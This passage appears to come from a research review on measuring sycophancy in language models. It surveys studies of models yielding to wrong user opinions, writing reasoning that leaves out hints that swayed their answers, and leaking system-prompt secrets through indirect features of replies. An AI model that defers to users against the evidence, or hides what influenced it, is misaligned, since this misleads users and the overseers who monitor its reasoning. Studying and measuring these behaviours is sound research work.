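- **Position consistency** applies when the evidence opposes the user, and rewards a reply that takes the side of the evidence.
- **The agreement penalty** lowers the reward for hedging and for endorsing the user's opinion.
- **Factual correctness** applies to mathematics and physics, and uses the same formula as context fidelity.

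Two of these terms may train the wrong behavior. The agreement penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user, so it discourages some correct answers. When two texts support opposite answers to a physics question, at least one supports a false answer, but the factual term still rewards agreement with the neutral reply to that text. The factual term therefore measures how closely an answer follows the supplied evidence rather than whether it is true.

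The trained models improved on SycophancyEval, an outside test set by Sharma and colleagues. On questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, training reduced how often the models gave in by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, although the training prompts had used a different format. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 71.5% to 55.0%. All five still gave in more than half the time. The test set also has questions where the user suggests the correct answer, but Mohsin and colleagues report results only for wrong suggestions, so the gains don't show whether the models got better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

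On the study's own factual questions, there was little left to improve. The share of replies that kept the model's neutral position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on average, and for Llama 3.1 it slipped from 97.1% to 96.9%. Llama 3.1's pressure score, on which lower is better, went from 0.030 to 0.031. (The study lists identical scores for the trained Llama 3.1 on factual and opinion questions, so these may be pooled figures.)

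### Entailment as a distance

The definition doesn't specify how to measure d. Mohsin and colleagues used an entailment model, a small language model that reads two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This suits free-form replies because the model can treat "No, the evidence is against it" and "I'm afraid that's wrong" as the same answer, so differences in tone need not count as influence.

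But entailment depends on the order of the texts, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. "The bridge opened in May 1950" implies that it opened in 1950, but not the reverse. Checking for contradiction also misses partial retreats. A model that changes "It's B" to "Many people say B, but you could be right" has moved toward the user without contradicting itself. Finally, the definition compares probabilities, while an entailment model compares individual replies. Two neutral replies can contradict each other by chance, as they do 48% of the time in the running example.

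The study's own validation revealed further problems. Mohsin and colleagues calculated their four scores on made-up replies, including sets simulating a perfectly resistant model, which always repeated its neutral answer, and a fully sycophantic one, which always agreed with the user.

| Score | Better direction | Resistant model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure sycophancy | Lower | 0.000 | 0.075 |
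| Context faithfulness | Higher | 0.001 | 0.748 |
| Context flip | Higher | 0.000 | 0.774 |
| Generic agreement | Lower | 0.000 | 0.008 |

The sycophantic model scored far higher than the resistant one on context faithfulness and context flip. The main part of the study defines context faithfulness as whether replies follow from the neutral answer, and context flip as whether opposed evidence produces contradictory replies. By these definitions, the resistant model should have scored near the top on both. The validation appendix describes the two scores differently, treating high context faithfulness as a sign that a model gives the same reply whatever the evidence. A context flip of −0.78 reported elsewhere in the study is also impossible for an average of probabilities. The reported gains on these two scores are therefore not good evidence that training made the models more responsive to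 evidence.

The pressure score has a different problem because it compares replies under low and high authority. A model that gives in completely to both a student and a Nobel laureate shows almost no difference. SWAY likewise misses any effect that the two opinions it compares have in common. The study's measure of kept positions avoids this problem by comparing each reply with a neutral one.

An entailment model is better suited to the narrower task of identifying which claim each reply makes. The experimenter can then compare how often each claim appears across many replies, and check a sample of the classifications by hand.

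### Training that weakens the response to evidence

Strict non-interference gives up the influence of correct opinions but not that of evidence. Training can weaken a model's response to evidence anyway.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* measured this loss in four models with downloadable weights, on four sets of questions. Unsupported yielding is the share of correct answers that a model drops when the user suggests a wrong one without giving a reason. Rational updating is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects after seeing evidence for the right one. Before any training, average unsupported yielding ranged from 17.1% in Qwen3 8B to 73.6% in Llama 3.2 3B.

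The researchers then trained the models to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure. On fact-checking questions, yielding in Llama 3.1 8B fell by 32.9 points, but updating fell further, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when it followed the words "I think". On questions about lesser-known people and works, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised updating by about 10 points. After this training, three of the four models yielded less on all four sets of questions, but each also updated less on three of them. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more on all four sets.

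Training on both behaviors together reduced the damage. On the fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1's yielding fell by 26.4 points and its updating rose slightly, but on a set of algebra problems, its yielding rose by 11.1 points. Overlap between the neurons involved in the two behaviors may partly explain the mixed results. Of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding on one set of questions, between 32 and 45, depending on the model, were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating. This overlap makes the behaviors difficult to separate cleanly, but the successes of joint training suggest that it is possible.

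The evidence in this study always supported the correct answer, so a model that always followed the notes would have received a perfect updating score. A fuller test would also include misleading notes.

### Testing with right opinions

If the user is always wrong and always states their opinion at the same point in the prompt, a test can't distinguish a model that rejects only wrong opinions from one that ignores all opinions. Three hypothetical models, each right on 70% of neutral questions, show how much this can matter.

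| Model | Keeps a correct answer against a wrong opinion | Corrects a mistake after a right opinion | Corrects a mistake after good evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores everything the user adds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores opinions, uses evidence | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Weighs opinions and evidence | 97% | 40% | 80% |

The usual test uses only the first column, so the first two models get perfect scores and the third comes last. Only the first two satisfy non-interference. Evidence responsiveness distinguishes the first model from the second, so it belongs in a test even if it isn't part of the definition of sycophancy. The second column matters to anyone who wants a model to learn from its users. Shapira and colleagues also call for evaluations that measure sycophancy and useful updating together.

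Such a test requires little more than changing the prompts. The experimenter can ask each question with no opinion, a correct opinion and a wrong one, put the opinion before the question in some prompts and after it in others, and repeat some runs with good and misleading evidence. Reading answers from a model's probabilities saves time, but Gupta and colleagues warn that the result can differ from what the model writes. Llama often wrote "(B)" instead of "B", and until they accounted for the bracket, the answer they read from the first token disagreed with the written answer on up to a fifth of prompts.

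The best model depends on how often users are right. If they are right 70% of the time, and equally often on easy and hard questions, the third model averages 78% accuracy. It answers 82% of questions correctly when the user is right and about 68% when the user is wrong. The other two models stay at 70% when users offer only opinions. If users are right only 10% of the time, the third model averages about 69%, slightly below the others.

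## Influence that the final answer does not show

Suppose two people ask a model whether antibiotics work against flu. The first says he thinks they do, and the model replies that antibiotics don't treat flu itself, although doctors prescribe them to flu patients who develop a bacterial infection. The second says he thinks they don't, and the model replies, "No, flu is a virus." Both replies are true and both amount to "no", so a test that compares only final answers would detect no influence. But the first person may well come away more inclined to ask for antibiotics.

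A user's opinion can also change the final answer without any sign of it in the reply. Comparing paired runs would reveal that change, but someone reading a single transcript could miss it.

### A secret the program never copies

Dorothy and Peter Denning, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (1977), distinguished explicit flows of information from implicit ones. In an explicit flow, the program calculates a value from the secret, as in `y := secret`. In an implicit flow, the secret decides which instructions run:

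```
y := 0
if secret = 1 then y := 1
print y
```

If the secret is either 0 or 1, this program always prints it, although no line copies `secret` into `y`. When the secret is 0, the program skips the second assignment, and skipping it reveals as much as running it.

The Dennings' method checks the text of a program before it runs. If a condition depends on a secret, the checker treats every variable assigned in the condition's branches as secret too. This is cautious, because the checker would also reject a program that set `y` to 1 in both branches, even though its output is the same for every secret.

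In a language model, the user's opinion can be the condition. It may determine which facts the reply includes, how firmly it states them, how long it is, or which line of reasoning leads to the answer, even if the reply never repeats the opinion.

The Dennings' way of checking does not carry over to neural networks, because it needs branches and labels that a checker can read. A neural network applies much the same arithmetic to every prompt and has no explicit branch for what the user believes. A cautious alternative is to label the whole reply as influenced, as Garby and colleagues' language does, but that would flag every reply to a user who states an opinion. Paired runs compare only outputs, so they do not need access to branches. They detect an implicit flow if it reaches a part of the reply that the experimenter compares.

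### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is the closest thing to a readable record of how a model reached its answer. It could show the model deferring to the user, as in "The user thinks it's A, so I'll go with A." If models always recorded such decisions, one transcript would be enough to detect sycophancy.

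Models' explanations don't always mention what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as a user's suggested answer. Models often switched to the suggested answer and gave a plausible explanation that left out the suggestion. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning models and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints it used 39% of the time.

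*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, and the study attributes the difference from the earlier 39% to hint design, model version and the method of classifying replies. Rates were lowest for hints that relied on social pressure, including sycophancy hints. A keyword search found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so a user who read only the answer would usually see no mention of the hint.

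An acknowledgement rate depends on which replies are in the denominator. *CRoS* (2026), a study of how to train models to reason more faithfully, starts with questions that a model answers correctly without a hint. Among the answers that change to the hint's wrong answer, it calculates the share whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. A model that samples its answers might give the hinted answer by chance, with no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is unlikely.

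Even a well-designed acknowledgement rate doesn't show how often users get a bad answer. For that, one has to multiply:

silent following = following rate × (1 − acknowledgement rate).

A model that follows 4% of hints and never acknowledges them has a silent-following rate of 4%. A model that follows 50% and acknowledges nine in ten of those has a rate of 5%. Judged on acknowledgement alone, the second model looks far better, although it follows more than 12 times as many hints. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models followed sycophancy hints 45.5% of the time, more often than any other type, and acknowledged them 43.6% of the time. If the 43.6% is a share of the replies that followed a hint, about 26% of all replies followed one silently.

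A model that acknowledges the influence of a user's opinion is being honest about it, but a model can be perfectly honest and still give in to every user. Whether the reasoning mentions the opinion makes no difference to non-interference. An acknowledgement matters to a person or program that monitors a model and has no second run for comparison.

### When the opinion changes the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe faithful reasoning in terms close to those of computer security. Information from the prompt should reach the answer through the written reasoning and not by a shortcut around it. They set three requirements:

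- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer, so I(prompt; answer | reasoning) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

To measure these without planting a hint, they calculated how sensitive the answer was to each part of the text, or blocked the model from using one part while it answered. They checked the measures on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, as classified by judge models. The sensitivity measures ranked the two models in the same order, while a measure based on blocking the reasoning ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, a random ranking would be right half the time, so this is weak evidence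 for the sensitivity measures.

Completeness also misses the implicit flow that matters most for measuring sycophancy. Suppose a user's belief in A leads a model to write a one-sided argument for A that never mentions the user, and the answer then follows from the argument. Given the reasoning, the prompt provides no further information about the answer, so the reasoning counts as complete even though the user's opinion determined all of it. To detect this influence, an experimenter has to compare the reasoning itself across paired runs.

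Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured sycophancy in five models that reason about images. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then had the user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a flat statement to an appeal to authority. They gave the original and new responses to language models, which scored sycophancy separately in the reasoning and the answer.

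The two scores rarely differed. Sycophantic reasoning led to a correct answer in only 0.1% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the model and the setting, and reasoning without signs of sycophancy led to the user's answer in at most 0.5%. Scoring the reasoning therefore added little to scoring the answers. The scores may agree partly because the same judges assigned both and could see the answer while they assessed the reasoning. The judges also looked for signs of giving in, which a smooth argument for the user's answer might not contain.

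An experiment by Islam and colleagues gives better evidence of whether the user's assertion affects the answer through the model's reasoning. They took the hardest cases, where a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, and replaced its reasoning with its own earlier, correct reasoning. They left the user's assertion in the prompt and had the model produce only the answer. This restored the correct answer 79.2% of the time on competition mathematics, so most of the influence there had passed through the reasoning. On yes-or-no questions about pathology images, it did so only 31.4% of the time. The assertion seems to have affected those answers mainly in some other way, perhaps because answering yes or no about an image depends less on written steps. The experiment covered three of the five models.

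*Sycophantic Anchors* looks for the sentence in a model's reasoning that commits it to an answer. In its test conversations, users talk about their doubts or personal stakes over several turns before suggesting a wrong answer to a science question. The study takes the reasoning up to a given sentence, generates 20 continuations with that sentence and 20 without it, and counts how many reach the right answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained at least one sentence that shifted accuracy by 50 percentage points or more, compared with 13% of the correct responses. These sentences tended to come early in the reasoning.

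The largest group of the model's sycophantic sentences, 41%, gave plausible but false reasons for the user's answer. Another 22% treated the user's suggestion as something to comply with. The false reasons resemble an implicit flow, since a sentence can argue for the answer without mentioning who suggested it. But the word "user" appeared ten times as often in the sycophantic sentences as in those that committed the model to a correct answer, so the user's influence was visible in some sycophantic sentences.

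The study also trained simple classifiers to detect sycophancy from each model's internal activations. Across four small models, their accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the committing sentence. Guessing would score 50%. The study treats the first range as close to chance and concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. The rise is clear, but all four classifiers scored above 50% before the reasoning began, so the prompt had probably already influenced some of the models.

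### Opinions the user never states

A user can reveal an opinion without stating it. For example, a user who asks "How soon will antibiotics clear up my flu?" assumes that antibiotics work against flu. Assistants can also infer opinions from a stored profile, past conversations or an inbox they have permission to read.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 5,000 prompts that contain a user's preference, such as a liberal or conservative outlook. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees. Some prompts summarize the preference, and others contain only raw material that implies it, such as emails, notes or browsing history. The material appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. A judge model read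 only the reasoning to check whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The answer was judged separately for whether it took the user's side.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded that decision less often when the preference was implied than when the prompt summarized it. Implied preferences were somewhat harder to read, but Gema and colleagues estimate that the gap would still be 13 to 14 percentage points if both kinds were equally clear. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 points in GLM 5.2 and 77 in OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four.

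In some cases, the reasoning may not mention the user's preference because the preference did not affect the answer. Answers took the user's side between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on how the preference was conveyed. Each scenario appears with both opposing preferences, so a model that always took the same side would match the user about half the time. Its reasoning would correctly show no decision to tailor the answer, but the study would count those matches as silent adoption. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. Comparing answers to the same scenario under opposite preferences would address it more directly, and the dataset already contains these pairs.

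Those are questions of opinion, and the evidence on factual questions is weaker. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy. The user always claimed to believe strongly in a wrong answer, and in half the runs a short self-description came before the question. The claim lowered average accuracy by 14 to 15 percentage points without the description and 15 to 16 points with it. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, the description did not significantly change how often the model adopted the wrong answer.

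This doesn't test implied opinions, because the user stated the opinion outright and the self-descriptions came from randomly chosen traits unrelated to the questions. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which couldn't show a change in firmness. Longer replies did become less firm. A judge model compared replies with and without the self-description and found the personalized one more hedged in 68% of moral dilemmas and 70% of requests for advice, where 50% would mean no effect. In debates, a self-description also made Qwen3 235B sound more open to the user's view, but a neutral text about Washington, D.C. did not.

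A test of implied opinions on facts would pair two profiles that suggest opposite beliefs and ask the same neutral question after each. The profiles could not differ in any other way that should affect the answer. For example, someone with kidney disease should get a different answer about a safe dose of a painkiller, because the disease changes which dose is safe. Opinions implied by phrasing are harder to isolate. Rewriting "How soon will antibiotics clear up my flu?" as "Do antibiotics work against flu?" removes the assumption that they work, but it also changes what the user is asking.

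### Guessing the opinion from the reply

A researcher may not know in advance where in a reply the influence will appear. One solution is to train a second model to find it. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) did this with secrets in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They put a random number in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it private and made ordinary requests, such as for a list of random numbers. They repeated this with many secrets and trained a small language model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the reply. They then tested it on replies it had not seen.

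The models refused every direct request for the secret. With the best combination of request and decoder, Fairoze and colleagues still recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus. Two of the eight models leaked no measurable information about secrets of four or more digits.

Secrets could be decoded even from replies without digits. In another test, the researchers paired 178 requests from real users with one-digit secrets and deleted all digits from the replies. A decoder that saw only an embedding, a list of numbers summarizing a text's meaning, guessed Claude Opus's secret correctly 61.3% of the time, against 10% for chance. For GPT-5.4, decoding from embeddings failed, but a decoder that used the reply's length was right 41.3% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the secrets before training,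 every decoder's accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that the training procedure did not produce the earlier results.

In an experiment closer to the problem of opinions, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus random selections of facts about a user and trained a decoder to tell from a routine email it wrote whether a particular fact had been in the context. The decoder detected 63.8% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 31.9% of those that were absent. A language model that looked for explicit mentions detected only 8.2%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. At that same rate, the decoder detected 14%, a much smaller advantage. In one case, it detected that the user had read two books on adoption, though the email never mentioned them. The experiment covered one model and one invented user.

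A decoder's success gives a lower bound on leakage, because no decoder can do better than the best possible guesser. If each fact were present half the time, this decoder would be right 66% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage would be at least log₂(0.66/0.5), or 0.40 bits. A decoder's failure is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a better decoder might succeed.

Fairoze and colleagues tested digits and remembered facts but not opinions, and they left other kinds of hidden information for future work. Gema and colleagues used a related method, a language model monitor that rates how far a reply caters to a user's preference. Given one reply that followed the preference and one that didn't, the monitor would rank the first higher 71% to 73% of the time. But it could see the preference in the prompt, so it didn't have to infer the user's opinion from the reply.

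Applying the decoder method to opinions would take several steps:

1. Ask each question equally often with each opinion, so that the question itself gives no clue to the opinion.
2. Remove anything that repeats the opinion, such as "I see why you'd say A".
3. Train the decoder on some questions and test it on others, showing it the options but not the user's remark.
4. Test it separately on replies that give the same final answer. Any success there comes from influence that the answer doesn't show.
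5. Repeat the training with shuffled opinions as a control.

Removing the opinion from the replies is the hardest step. A script can delete every digit, but a reply can allude to an opinion in many ways, and a reply that corrects a misunderstanding has to state it. The experimenter could instead ask for a text that isn't addressed to the user, such as an encyclopedia entry on the same question. Testing whether a decoder can guess which of two opinions the user stated also takes more data than testing whether it can guess one of ten digits, because chance accuracy is 50% rather than 10%. On 80 test replies, a decoder would have to be right about 60% of the time to beat chance convincingly, while on 1,000 replies about 53% would be enough.

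The results for secret numbers may not carry over to opinions, because a model normally doesn't have to hide a user's opinion. The models leaked the secret largely by avoiding it, and a more forceful instruction made the leak worse. With Claude Opus, one decoder got 5% of digits right after a one-line instruction and 64% after a long formal policy. Accuracy stayed at about chance for other numbers in the same context, which the model had not been told to protect. An instruction to disregard the user's opinion might still have a similar effect, if the model then avoids points it would otherwise have made.

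### Deciding which differences count

Comparing more features of a reply never lowers the measured leakage, because an observer who sees more of the reply can guess the user's opinion at least as well. If the full text leaks nothing about that opinion, no part of it does, but hardly any useful assistant would meet that standard.

The table gives the mutual information, in bits, for two invented models that always answer "no" to the flu question. Half the users believe "yes" and half believe "no". One model hedges in 70% of its replies to users who believe "yes" and 20% of its replies to those who believe "no". The other hedges equally often with both groups. Both models begin with "I can see why you'd think so" whenever the user is wrong, and never otherwise.

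| Features compared | Model that hedges | Model that is only polite |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 0 | 0 |
| Final answer and firmness | 0.19 | 0 |
| Whole reply | 1 | 1 |

A test of the final answer misses the hedging, while a test of the whole reply gives both models the maximum score because of one polite sentence. Only the middle row distinguishes the two models. A decoder that reads the whole reply has the same problem, because it will use the easiest clue, which may be tone or the order of the points rather than a missing fact.

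Testing many features separately makes a false alarm likely. If an experimenter checks 20 unrelated features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a model that ignores opinions has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 0.25% per feature brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but makes real influence harder to detect.

A short list fixed in advance avoids most of this, but it can leave out the feature that changed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that most research on unfaithful reasoning plants one known cue and measures one predefined behavior. It instead searches ordinary conversations for prompt changes that alter the model's behavior. A broad search can find candidate features, which the experimenter can then test on fresh questions.

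The best features to measure are those that could change what a reader believes about the question, such as the answer, its stated certainty, and the facts included for or against it. One way to combine them is to show the reply to someone who doesn't know the user's opinion, then ask how likely the answer seems to be correct. The Pander Score's judge models do something similar. Hedging and one-sided evidence should change this estimate, but greetings and compliments should barely affect it.

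The choice of facts is the hardest feature to judge. When a model mentions bacterial infections to the person who believes in antibiotics, it might be softening the "no" or explaining where their mistake came from. Paired runs can't distinguish the two, so someone has to judge whether the choice of facts was misleading.
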